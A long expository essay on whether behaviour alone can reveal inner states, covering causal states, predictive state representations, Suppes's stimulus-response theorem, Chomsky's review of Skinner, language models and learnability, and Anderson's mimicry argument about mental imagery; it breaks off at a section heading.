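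Sorting histories by whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd allows predictions that no finite window allows. Each of the two classes contains infinitely many histories, but the observer only has to remember which class the current history is in and switch classes at each 1.

She can't use these classes until the first 0 appears. The source spends two thirds of its time in A, so before she has seen anything, the next symbol is 1 with probability 2/3. This probability rises to 3/4 after one 1, returns to 2/3 after a second, and keeps alternating until a 0 appears. *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) therefore counts four classes for this source, including two that apply only before the first 0.

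An algorithm can find the two lasting classes without any information about A and B. Shalizi and Shalizi describe one in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*. It begins by treating all histories as equivalent, then splits a class whenever a statistical test shows that the probabilities of the next symbol differ between histories in that class. Given 10,000 symbols from the even process, it found two classes, and its predictions for strings of ten symbols had an average error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2.

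The usual alternative is to fit hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random from step to step and determines the chance of each symbol. Shalizi and Shalizi fitted models with one to ten hidden states and kept the one that did best on fresh data. Its average error was 1.15. In this test, the method that began with the record did far better, partly because the hidden-state models started from a general-purpose structure. Shalizi and Shalizi accept that the hidden-state models would have done well if the right structure had been among the candidates. With only 100 symbols, both methods did badly.

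### Infinitely many classes for two hidden states

James Crutchfield, Cosma Shalizi and others call these classes causal states. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield define them as sets of histories with the same probabilities for everything that follows. They are the smallest summary of the past that predicts as well as the whole past. The definition doesn't establish that the states are causal. Shalizi and Shalizi admit that this isn't clear, and say that they use the name because the others are more awkward.

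The even process has two hidden states and two lasting causal states because, once the observer knows the current hidden state, she can work out the next one from the next symbol. In other systems, the number of hidden states and the number of causal states can be very different. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extends the theory to systems that receive stimuli. One of its examples could describe a person who has to repeat a series of signals, each "left" or "right". When he is attentive, he always answers correctly, and half the time he then starts to drift. When he is drifting, half the time he answers correctly and goes on drifting. Otherwise he makes an error, which makes him attentive again.

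After an error, an observer knows that he is attentive. After n correct answers in a row since then, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 1) that he is still attentive, so the chance of an error on the next signal is

n / (2(n + 1)).

This chance is 0 straight after an error, then 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on towards 1/2. It differs for every n, so each n needs its own class, and a person with two hidden states therefore has infinitely many causal states. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) describes processes whose causal states are too numerous to arrange even in an infinite list.

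These classes record what an ideal observer knows about the person. He may be drifting both after two correct answers and after three, in which case his inner state is the same although the classes differ. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* notes that hidden states are not, in general, classes of histories. Staddon's translation of "state" into "set of equivalent histories" is therefore exact only if the history determines which state the organism is in. Otherwise, a class of histories corresponds to a set of probabilities for the possible inner states.

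### States made of predictions

The observer can avoid the infinite list of classes by keeping track of one number. Let f be the chance that the next answer is an error. After an error she sets f to 0, and after a correct answer she replaces f with

1 / (4(1 − f)).

Starting from 0, this gives 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, as before. The number f contains everything in the past that matters for the future, and it is a prediction about something anyone can observe, so the observer doesn't have to mention attention.

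Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh developed this idea in *Predictive Representations of State*. A test is a sequence of stimuli with a specified response to each, and its prediction is the probability of those responses if someone presents those stimuli. A predictive state representation keeps the predictions for a few core tests up to date and calculates all other predictions from them. For the even process, one core test is enough, such as whether the next symbol is 1. If the probability of that is q, the probability that the next two symbols are 1 and then 0 is q − ½.

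Such a representation never has to be larger than the hidden-state model. An observer's knowledge of which of n hidden states the system is in consists of n probabilities that add up to 1, so only n − 1 of them are free to vary. The probability of passing any test is the average of its probabilities in each state, weighted by how likely each state is. So n − 1 well-chosen predictions are always enough, and sometimes fewer will do.

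In a hidden Markov model, each symbol has a table of probabilities for moving between hidden states, and multiplying these tables gives the probability of any string of symbols. Herbert Jaeger's observable operator models, introduced in 2000, keep the multiplication but allow negative entries, as long as no string ends up with a negative probability. The numbers in the model therefore don't have to be probabilities of being in a hidden state.

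Some processes have a small operator model but no equivalent hidden Markov model of any finite size. In Jaeger's example, a two-symbol "probability clock", one symbol turns the model's state like a clock hand, by an angle that never adds up to a whole number of full turns. During a long run of that symbol, the probability of getting it again keeps rising and falling without settling into an exactly repeating cycle. In a finite hidden Markov model, that probability always approaches either a fixed value or a cycle that repeats after a fixed number of steps.

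| Source | Hidden states needed | Classes of histories | Predictions to keep up to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even process | 2 | 2, plus 2 before the first 0 | 1 |
| Person who drifts | 2 | Infinitely many | 1 |
| Probability clock | No finite number | Infinitely many | 2 |

So a summary of the record can replace a hidden state without losing predictive power, and the summary isn't always the larger of the two. However, the clock isn't evidence against hidden states, because the proof rules out only explanations with a finite number of separate states. A cognitivist could still explain the clock with a hidden dial that takes a continuous range of positions.

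### Malicki's theorem

Philosophers reached a related question through functionalism, the view that the mind is essentially a computing device. Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are internal states of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time. The idea appealed partly because it seemed to give a precise account of mental states without reducing them to behaviour.

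Malicki (2021), in *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, examines whether the internal states of a Turing machine can be told apart by behaviour. Behaviour here means everything an observer could see of the tape and of the position of the head that reads it. A state's disposition is the collection of all the behaviour that could follow if the machine started in that state. Malicki proves that for every Turing machine there is another that behaves in exactly the same way and in which no two internal states have the same disposition.

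The proof merges states that have the same disposition. If q and q′ are two such states, the steps that lead the machine into q can be redirected to q′ one at a time, and nobody watching the tape could notice. Once no steps lead to q, it can be removed. Malicki orders the states so that the redirections cannot repeat in a cycle. The procedure must therefore end, and no two of the remaining states then have the same disposition.

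If some Turing machine describes a person's mind, a machine whose states an observer could tell apart by behaviour describes it equally well. Malicki concludes that machine functionalism alone can't prevent mental states from being reduced to behavioural ones. A functionalist who prefers the original machine needs a further argument, for example that the brain really does contain distinct states that behaviour can't tell apart. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) draws the distinction she would need between systems that share a structure and systems that merely produce the same observations over time.

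The theorem lets us remove only duplicate states, so a machine with fifty states that all behave differently keeps all fifty. It supports behaviourism less than it first seems to, because it shows how to identify inner states by what they dispose the machine to do, but not how to model the machine without them.

The theorem's force also depends on what the tape stands for. Putnam took the tape to be the environment, which anyone can observe. Jerry Fodor and others hold that thinking consists of operations on mental representations, and on a computational version of their view, the tape is part of the mind. If Jones expects to meet Cecil at the station, his tape holds a representation of meeting Cecil there. The theorem still applies, but Malicki says the dispositions should then be called representational. A behaviourist can't observe Jones's tape and would not accept that it exists.

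### A model of the world in an agent's choices

The results so far are about the state of the organism, while *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is about its environment. The paper proves that anyone who knows how a sufficiently capable agent would act for each of many goals can work out, to a good approximation, how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

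Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it has at least two actions to choose from. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent follows a fixed rule that gives an action for each history and goal. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another, the estimate P̂ that an observer can extract from the agent's rule satisfies

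|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

To see how the extraction works, suppose a switch opens a door with some unknown probability. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. Both involve pressing the switch 100 times, but in one the door must open at most k times, and in the other it must open more than k times. Each option begins with a different action, so the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the option that is more likely to succeed. The observer raises k until the choice changes. If it changes at about 70, the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

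The bound is fairly tight for outcomes with probability near ½ but loose for rare ones. If an agent achieves half the best possible success rate on goals with up to 201 steps, a probability of ½ can be recovered from its behaviour to within 0.07. The same is true of an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best rate on goals with up to 1,001 steps. But for an outcome with probability 0.001, the permitted error in both cases is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so an agent can be competent and still know little about rare events.

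A second theorem shows why the long goals matter. If an agent is perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action, but is not competent at longer ones, an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that did not meet the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and this error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

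The theorem assumes that an agent sees the full state of its surroundings, which limits its use in psychology because animals rarely do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that see only part of that state. The theorem is also harder to apply to animals because an experimenter can give an artificial agent a goal but has to guess what a rat wants.

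"World model" is also a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to many different things, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing a model implicitly. The theorem is about a model in this implicit sense. Richens and colleagues extract the model from the agent's choices alone, whereas some researchers look for world models in a network's internal activity. The extracted model describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent takes the environment to be like. They can recover something closer to the agent's own view if they assume that it acts competently by the standards of its own model, but they acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that it has one.

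### Is such a state a concession to cognitivism?

A behaviourist can answer that accepting states of this kind concedes nothing. A state defined as a class of histories is an intervening variable, since it only summarises how past stimuli and responses relate to future ones. If Staddon's first pigeon tries the left key because of its state, that means it has one of the histories after which pigeons try the left key. In a footnote to *Operant Behavior*, Staddon wonders why radical behaviourists object to states. Skinner already defined stimuli and responses as classes of events, and a state is similarly a class of histories. The world model of Richens and colleagues can also be read this way, as a compact description of what an agent would do for each of many goals.

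The cognitivist can reply that the summary must describe something that exists now. The two pigeons face the same keys in the same kind of box, and their training is over, so it can affect them only through whatever it left behind. If the two histories had left everything in the same condition, or with the same chances of being in each condition, the birds would be equally likely to try the left key. Since they aren't, something their training left behind must differ.

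This argument seems right, but it doesn't show that the difference is inside the animal. An ant may behave differently on its second trip because it left a scent on the ground during the first, and a forgetful person may rely on a notebook. An experimenter can often rule out such external records by moving the animal to fresh surroundings. If the difference remains, she has good evidence that inner states exist, which Skinner also accepted.

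Cognitivism requires inner states that represent something. *Stentor* retains some effect of its first encounter with the carmine, as a leaky bowl retains some of the last glass of water, but neither has to represent anything. The world model that can be recovered from an agent's choices comes closer to a representation, because it is about the environment and can be more or less accurate. But Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. An agent that looked up every move in an enormous list would satisfy the theorem as well as one that thought ahead.

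## Did results about grammar and automata refute behaviourism?

*How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* points out that textbooks on language development often present behaviourism as having lost an argument with Noam Chomsky. In the following decade, other critics offered a formal proof that behaviourist theories cannot account for some things people do. Such a limit would be surprising, because summing over the hidden states of a cognitive model gives a behavioural model with the same predictions. The proof and the replies to it depend on assumptions about what a behaviourist may put into a theory.

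### Chomsky's review of Skinner

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain speech in the terms he had used for rats pressing levers. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, argued that terms such as "stimulus" and "deprivation" cover almost nothing people say if we use them as literally as in the laboratory, and are new names for the old mental vocabulary if we use them loosely.

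Skinner held that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. But the same person might have said "Tilted" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?", and Skinner could only attribute each remark to a different property. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky wrote, so the stimulus can't be used to predict what someone will say. Skinner similarly traced requests to deprivation, but Chomsky thought that "deprived of" was just an odd way of saying "wants". An experimenter can measure a rat's deprivation in hours without food, but if a man says "Give me the book", the only sign that he is deprived of the book is that he asks for it.

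Chomsky also argued that Skinner's account of grammar was too simple. Skinner described a sentence as a set of key words in a grammatical frame. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "marking papers can be a nuisance" have the same frame but different grammatical structures, since we say "struggling artists are a nuisance" but "marking papers is a nuisance". Chomsky concluded that speakers recognise new sentences because they have internalised a grammar, which children construct remarkably fast and without careful training by their parents.

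However, Chomsky didn't object to Skinner's restriction to observables. He wrote that without independent evidence from the nervous system, anyone who studies the causes of behaviour has only the record of inputs and the present response, and has to look for the function that connects them. He saw "no possible grounds for argument" about this. He and Skinner disagreed about how complicated the function is and how much the organism contributes to it. In his review, Chomsky therefore argued against a particular theory and a way of doing research, but he didn't prove that no behavioural model of speech exists.

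Kenneth MacCorquodale, who had helped to distinguish intervening variables from hypothetical constructs, published the best-known behaviourist reply in 1970. He read *Verbal Behavior* as a hypothesis that the laws found in the laboratory also govern speech, and pointed out that nobody had yet tested it. He complained that Chomsky had attacked doctrines Skinner didn't hold, such as the idea that rewards work by reducing a drive. Chomsky had spent several paragraphs on evidence against that idea, including monkeys that learned when their only reward was a look out of a window, though he mentioned in passing that Skinner rejected it.

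MacCorquodale's reply is fair, but it leaves Skinner with a research programme and very few results. A behaviourist could test the claim about "Dutch" by altering the brushwork and seeing whether people say the word less often. Until someone does such experiments, identifying the stimulus only after hearing the response explains nothing.

### Mirror-image strings

In 1968 Thomas Bever, Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett published what they called a formal limitation of associationism. Associationists explain thought by links that experience forms between mental states, so that having one state tends to bring on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* traces the idea from the British empiricists through the behaviourists to modern connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks. Bever, Fodor and Garrett took associationists to be committed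 to rules mentioning only items that could occur in the behaviour itself.

They then considered strings whose second half is the first half reversed, such as abba or abaaba. People can learn to recognise these, and three rules generate them all:

X → aXa, X → bXb, X → nothing.

To make abba, we start with X, replace it with aXa, replace the new X with bXb to get abXba, and then delete the X. The X marks where the next pair of letters goes, and it never appears in a finished string. Since X isn't an item of behaviour, Bever, Fodor and Garrett concluded that associationists can't use these rules.

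The X is hard to do without. Suppose the rule were "replace aa with abba", which mentions only letters. It correctly turns aa into abba, but applied to the first two letters of aabbaa it gives abbabbaa, which isn't a mirror image. The rule works only in the middle of a string, and no letter marks the middle.

English has a similar structure. In "the cheese the rat the cat chased ate was old", the verbs come in the reverse order of their nouns. Grammar allows any number of such layers of nesting, though most people lose track at about three.

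A separate argument shows that no finite automaton can recognise all mirror-image strings. The beginning ab can be completed by ba, aab by baa, aaab by baaa, and so on. Each of these endings completes only its own beginning, so the beginnings belong to infinitely many different classes of histories. A machine with a finite number of states must treat two of them alike, and will therefore misjudge some string. If every string has exactly 20 letters, a finite machine can recognise the mirror-image ones, but halfway through it has to distinguish all 1,024 possible first halves.

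Neither argument shows that the behaviour can't be described in observable terms. The rule "Say yes if the string has an even number of letters and reads the same backwards" refers only to the stimulus and the response. A behavioural model can contain this rule, because it may use any function of the history. The 1968 proof excludes it only on the assumption that a behaviourist must build everything from links between items. Some behaviourists did work that way, and the proof applies to their theories, which are much narrower than behaviourism as a whole.

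### Suppes's theorem

Patrick Suppes thought that critics had claimed far more than they had proved. In response, his *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata* (1969) proved that for any connected finite automaton, there is a stimulus-response model that comes to match it exactly in the long run. An automaton is connected if each of its other states can be reached from its starting state by some sequence of inputs.

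His simplest example is a rat in a maze. At each junction the rat sees a black or a white card and turns left or right. The experimenter rewards turns according to this table:

| Previous turn | Card | Rewarded turn |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Black | Left |
| Left | White | Right |
| Right | Black | Right |
| Right | White | Left |

The rat should turn the same way as last time if the card is black and the other way if it is white. A rat that has learned this in effect tracks whether it has passed an even or odd number of white cards.

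Suppes treated the previous turn and the present card together as one stimulus. There are four such pairs, and the correct turn for each never changes. Linking each card alone to a turn would not work. If the rat has just turned left, it should turn right at a white card, but then left at the next white card, so each reward would undo the effect of the last.

At first no pair is linked to a turn, so the rat guesses. After each guess, the reinforcement shows the correct turn, and with some fixed probability the pair becomes linked to it. A linked pair always produces the correct turn, so the link never changes. Because the automaton is connected and every card and every guess has some chance of occurring, the rat keeps meeting any pair it hasn't yet learned, and with probability 1 it eventually learns them all.

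Phoebe Diebold and Ebbe Ebbesen trained two pigeons to behave like a two-state automaton of this kind. The birds produced sequences of several hundred responses with an error rate below 1 per cent.

Suppes also applied the theorem to plans. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had attacked stimulus-response theory in 1960 and proposed that people act on plans made of TOTE ("test, operate, test, exit") units. Someone hammering a nail checks whether it is flush, hits it if it isn't, checks again and stops when it is. A hierarchy of such units can be written as a finite automaton, so a stimulus-response model can come to match it.

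### States disguised as responses

The theorem treats the automaton's inner states as the organism's responses. In the maze this is harmless, because the last turn is both something the rat did and all it needs to remember. It causes trouble in another of the paper's examples, in which pupils add numbers column by column.

A pupil adding 47 + 15 and 42 + 10 first writes 2 in both sums, and the next column contains a 4 and a 1. The previous response and the present stimulus are therefore the same, yet she should now write 6 in the first sum and 5 in the second. The difference is the carried 1, which is a state of the automaton but not part of the answer she writes. She can make it a response by writing a small 1 above the column, but if she carries it in her head, a behaviourist who calls it a response has only renamed an inner state.

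R. J. Nelson, a philosopher who had argued in 1969 that behaviourism is false, made this objection in general form. Some automata only accept or reject their input, but others also produce outputs, which need not reveal the automaton's state. Nelson argued that Suppes's treatment of responses left no room for a proper concept of internal state. In *Behaviorism, finite automata, and stimulus response theory*, Nelson (1975) added that some automata can be explained but not predicted. We can describe how their states change and what they output, but predicting the next output requires either the complete history or information about the present state. David Kieras also argued in 1976 that the theorem's reach depended on equating states with responses.

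The computer scientist Michael Arbib doubted that an organism could feed back a full record of its own state along with every new stimulus. He wrote that he was "charmed" by how far stimulus-response theorists would go to avoid positing internal states directly. He also thought learning would take too long. His example was a plan with eight components, each with four possible states. That makes 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, so with two possible stimuli there are 131,072 pairs of combination and stimulus to learn.

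Suppose that all pairs come up equally often and that each has a one in ten chance of becoming linked whenever it does. The average number of trials needed to learn N pairs is then

10N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

This is about 83 for the four pairs in the maze and about 16 million for Arbib's plan. The theorem guarantees success in both cases because it sets no time limit.

In *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies*, Suppes (1969) replied that Arbib had not shown that any real task needs so many states. Column addition needs only two. He pointed out that a hundred coin tosses have 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes but only one of them occurs, and an organism may likewise need only a tiny fraction of the possible connections. He accused the critics of "negative dogma" without negative proof, and dismissed the paper by Bever, Fodor and Garrett as "a melange of confusions" without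 identifying them. He expected the numbers to be small, but admitted that this was a conjecture.

By 1975 Suppes had moved much closer to his critics. In *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism* he agreed with Nelson about internal states, but thought the main weakness of his own theorem was its assumption that the experimenter indicates the right response every time. She can't do this for responses she can't see, so Suppes and William Rottmayer had proved a version in which the learner hears only "correct" or "incorrect".

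In this version, someone looks at a line drawing, makes a series of hidden responses to its parts, and then says whether it belongs to a certain class. If she is correct, parts that had no links may become linked to the hidden responses she has just made, and if she is wrong, existing links may dissolve. In the long run she classifies drawings just as the automaton does, but her internal process need not have the same structure. Suppes called it "a matter of terminology" whether the hidden steps are responses or internal states.

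He also accepted that a theorem about the long run doesn't explain how people learn. He observed that programmers learn very little of what they want to know about computers from a theory of which functions are computable. A useful theory of learning would predict roughly when a learner makes her last error, and he didn't yet have such a theory.

### What the proofs rule out

The results about mirror-image strings limit what particular classes of model can do. No finite automaton can accept all such strings and reject all others, and rules that only link observable items can't generate them in the usual way. Suppes's 1969 theorem doesn't overcome the first limit, because it covers only finite automata. But nobody has recognised strings of unlimited length, so the limit counts against finite machines as models of people only if we ignore people's limited memory. Linguists do so to describe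 a speaker's knowledge of a grammar separately from the limits and errors that affect its use, a separation that a behaviourist is unlikely to accept.

In 1967, E. Mark Gold published a different kind of result, a proof about what can be learned from given data. Suppose a child hears only correct sentences, and her language might be any finite set of sentences or one particular infinite set. If she settles on the infinite set at some point, she may be wrong, because her language might contain only the sentences she has already heard, in which case nothing she hears later would correct her. If she never settles on the infinite set, she fails when it is the right one.

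Gold's theorem applies to every learner, whatever is inside it. It supports Chomsky's view that children must start with some restriction on the languages they consider, but that restriction could also be inborn connections in a stimulus-response model. Suppes explicitly allowed for connections "coded in the genes". The theorem's conclusion also depends on the data the learner receives. Chomsky assumed in 1959 that children receive corrections, and with enough of them the child in the example could discover her mistake.

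None of these results applies to every theory without mental terms. The state of a finite automaton is not a mental term, and neither is the X in the rules for mirror images. If a theory of the grammar in someone's head gives probabilities for what she might say, it too has a behavioural equivalent. The proofs refuted some simple theories that behaviourists had proposed, but could not have refuted behaviourism as a whole.

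### Language models and the argument about learning

Large language models have reopened the part of this dispute that concerns learning. During its initial training, a language model predicts the next word of a text and is then given the correct one, which is the kind of reinforcement Suppes assumed in 1969. When the model generates text, each word becomes part of its next input, as the rat's last turn did in the maze. It can also write out the steps of a calculation, as the pupil jots down the carried 1.

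Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that the success of language models refutes Chomsky's approach to language, because the models learn grammar from text without built-in grammatical rules. In 2025 Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued more moderately that the models should make linguists rethink old arguments about what is learnable, but do not replace theories of linguistic structure.

The models seem to refute the claim that a general learning procedure could never acquire English grammar from examples. They don't show that children learn that way, since the largest models train on far more words than any child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, therefore limits the training text to at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter by early adolescence. Models trained within this limit still learn a good deal of grammar, which weakens the argument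 from scarce data.

In the 1980s, *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning* argued that the neural networks of the time succeeded because their designers had built linguistic rules into them. This objection is much weaker against current language models, because their designers supply a general architecture and a large amount of text.

Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) make a more recent case against learning by association in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that present AI systems struggle to recombine familiar parts in new ways because of their architecture, and that more data won't fix this. Their examples include models that could solve competition mathematics problems but failed when they had to chain two elementary ones. Current models handle much longer and harder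 chains of reasoning, so such failures are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

Their theoretical argument is more interesting, and it also creates a problem for cognitivists. People who can think that John loves Mary can generally think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that a network could be wired to have one ability without the other, so networks don't explain why the two go together. Eponon and colleagues draw on the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who replied that a machine that manipulates structured symbols could likewise be programmed to write "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". So cognitivists who posit structured representations need a further assumption to explain the pattern, just as associationists do.

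Even if associationism were right, behaviourism would not be vindicated, because associationists accept inner states and make claims about how experience links them. Judged only by its inputs and outputs, a language model is a behavioural model in the strict sense, because it gives the probability of each next word for any preceding text. But it calculates those probabilities through a very large number of intermediate quantities, and researchers have to examine these to find out whether any represent something.

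## Can behaviour show which hidden process produced it?

Cognitivists who agree that people have inner representations still have to find out what those representations are like, usually from behaviour alone. In the 1970s they argued about mental images. Some thought a person who pictures a map or turns a letter round in her head uses an inner array laid out like a picture. Others thought she uses an abstract description made of statements about lines and angles, in the same format that stores the meaning of sentences.

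### Pictures and descriptions

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour can't show which hidden process produced it. A theory about the form of a representation predicts almost nothing without the processes that use it, so every experiment tests the two together. Anderson proved that a theorist who changes the representation can usually keep the same predictions by changing the processes as well.

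His proof divides a model into three processes. E encodes a stimulus as an inner representation, T transforms one representation into another, and D turns the last representation into a response. The response to a stimulus s is then D(T(E(s))). Let f be a rule that translates each representation into a second format, and let f⁻¹ translate it back. A rival model that works in the second format can use these processes:

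E\*(s) = f(E(s)), T\*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x))), D\*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x)).

Each time the rival model applies f and then f⁻¹, they cancel out, so D\*(T\*(E\*(s))) equals D(T(E(s))). The two models therefore give the same response to every stimulus, which psychologists call mimicry.

Anderson applied the argument to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard. People saw a letter at an angle and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. They took longer the further the letter was from upright. In Anderson's picture model, the letter is a grid of filled and empty squares. The model rotates the grid in small steps until it is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. In his description model, the letter R is a list of line segments with their lengths and angles, and the model changes the numbers for the letter's orientation in small steps. Both models take longer for larger angles.

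The small steps are an extra assumption in both models, and Anderson thought it equally arbitrary in each. The picture model may seem to explain the result better because a real object has to pass through the angles in between, but a computer can redraw a grid at any angle in one go.

He concluded that nobody could establish whether images are pictorial, "barring decisive physiological data". The brain evidence of the time wasn't decisive. Some studies suggested that the right hemisphere was better at spatial tasks, but this could be because it stores descriptions of what things look like, or because it contains the procedures for spatial tasks.

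Anderson thought theories of imagery could still be tested, because an experiment that refutes a representation and its processes also refutes every model that mimics them. He preferred to build one model that fitted all the known results, which nobody had yet done, rather than try to rule out every possible rival.

### Time and effort

Two critics replied in *Psychological Review*, which had published Anderson's argument. Hayes-Roth (1978) argued in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, an early version of his reply, that the theorem didn't support Anderson's conclusion. He objected, among other things, to the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of the two models.

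The assumption that two mental formats can be translated into each other fails when one leaves out information the other keeps. Suppose a description of a map records only that the church is to the left of the school, while a picture also records the distance between them. Two maps that differ only in that distance have different pictures but the same description, so no rule can recover the picture from the description. If people can later say which map had the wider gap, they can't be relying on that description alone.

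Anderson had stated this condition himself, and he assumed, probably correctly, that a full enough description could contain everything in a picture. But a theorist who keeps adding detail to the description until it matches the picture has learned from the behaviour what information people keep, so the experiments leave open only the format of that information.

The other critic was the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who thought that mental images were descriptions but rejected Anderson's claim that behaviour couldn't show whether they were. He argued mainly that two processes can produce the same outputs but differ in time and effort. One pupil multiplies 7 by 300 by adding up three hundred sevens, and another multiplies 7 by 3 and writes two noughts after the result. Both get 2,100, but the first takes much longer, and would take longer still with 7 × 400. Pylyshyn had already argued in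 1978, in *What has language to do with perception?*, that a model has to do more than match behaviour.

Anderson's general construction takes extra steps, because the rival model has to translate each representation back, transform it and translate it forward again. If one step of rotation takes 20 milliseconds and each translation takes 30, the rival needs 80 milliseconds per step, so it predicts that response times will rise four times as steeply with the angle. Anderson saw this problem and replied that the rival might work faster, and that we don't know enough about the brain to rule that out. He also pointed out that a simpler rival often exists, as with the letters, where the description model changes the orientation directly without translating anything.

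Pylyshyn called such evidence "relative complexity evidence" and thought it the main kind available for choosing between computational theories, according to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, which criticises his approach. Only theories that make claims about time can be tested this way. *The Place of Time in Cognition* (2020) notes that many models of categorisation and memory make no such claims, because they have no parameter for how long a process takes.

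Response times also reveal a mechanism only if they depend on it, rather than on what a person believes about the task. *Mental imagery* (Pylyshyn, 2002) illustrates this with a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a certain longer pattern. An engineer could search the wiring and never find the cause, because the box is sending English words in Morse code. Two short pulses stand for "i" and one for "e", so the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the same box sent words in another language, the pattern would be different.

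Pylyshyn thought that many imagery experiments didn't show which process produced their results. People take longer to shift their attention between distant points on an imagined map, but this might be because they know it would take longer on a real map and are simulating that. He proposed a behavioural test in which researchers change what people believe about the situation and see whether the times change. If the times change, they don't reflect a fixed mechanism. This test intervenes on the person, and Anderson's theorem doesn't establish which of two models will need new assumptions to explain the result.

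### One comparison at a time, or all at once

Even precise response times can fit more than one process. In 1966 Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits, then a test digit, and asked whether it had been in the list. The average response took about 397 milliseconds plus 38 for each digit in the list. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time. The times rose equally steeply for "yes" and "no" answers, so he inferred that people go through the whole list even after finding a match.

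The obvious alternative is that people make all the comparisons at once. Suppose each comparison takes a random time with an average of 38 milliseconds, and that its chance of finishing in the next millisecond doesn't depend on how long it has been running. If n comparisons run independently, the last one finishes after an average of

38 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) milliseconds.

Going from one digit to six would then add only 55 milliseconds, not the 190 that Sternberg's figures imply, and each extra digit would add less than the one before. The straight line in Sternberg's results is evidence against this model.

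In the early 1970s James Townsend showed that another parallel model, in which the comparisons share a fixed capacity, does produce a straight line. With six comparisons under way, each runs at a sixth of full speed, and the first finishes after 38 milliseconds on average. The remaining five then share the capacity, so the next finishes after another 38 milliseconds on average. The average total for n digits is therefore 38n milliseconds, as in the serial model.

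The two models match in more than their averages if the serial model's comparisons have the same kind of random duration and occur in random order. Both models then assign the same probability to every order of finishing and every set of finishing times, so an experimenter could not tell them apart even by seeing each comparison finish.

### Changing one process and not another

In 1969, Sternberg proposed the additive-factor method as a way to learn more from response times. The experimenter varies two features of a task at once. If each feature affects only one stage of processing, the two stages are different, and the stages follow one another, the delays the two features cause should add up.

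He had already used this reasoning with the memory task. People memorised one, two or four digits, and the test digit was either clear or behind a checkerboard pattern that made it hard to read. They might clean up the image once and then compare it with each remembered digit, or they might compare the raw image, which would slow down every comparison.

For example, the pattern could add either 70 milliseconds once or 20 milliseconds for every comparison to the times that the 1966 formula gives for a clear digit.

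| Digits in memory | Clear test digit | Pattern adds 70 ms once | Pattern adds 20 ms per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 ms | 505 ms | 455 ms |
| 2 | 473 ms | 543 ms | 513 ms |
| 4 | 549 ms | 619 ms | 629 ms |

On the first day, the pattern slowed responses and also made response times rise somewhat more steeply with list length. After a day of practice, it added nearly the same amount of time to responses at each list length, as the first explanation predicts.

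Selective influence is the assumption that each feature of the task changes only the process it is supposed to change. Under this assumption, an experimenter can distinguish serial from parallel processing. Suppose processes A and B each take 100 milliseconds, and the experimenter can lengthen each one separately to 200.

| Arrangement | Neither longer | A longer | B longer | Both longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
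| B starts when A ends | 200 ms | 300 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms |
| Both start together, response waits for both | 100 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Both start together, response waits for the first | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms |

In the first row, lengthening both processes delays the response by the sum of the two separate delays. In the second row the delay is less than that sum, and in the third it is more. Townsend and Georgie Nozawa developed this into a general method in 1995 for durations that vary at random. A parallel system that waits for both processes before responding could still produce the first row, but only if the manipulation that lengthened one process also changed how long the other took. Anyone defending the parallel account therefore has to give up selective influence, and should explain how the manipulation affects the other process.

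Additive delays are weaker evidence for a strict sequence of stages. In 1979 James McClelland showed that delays can add up almost exactly even when each process continuously passes partial results to the next. In that case the digit experiment would still suggest that people have separate processes for reading and comparing, but not that one finishes before the other starts.

### Response-time models that fit anything

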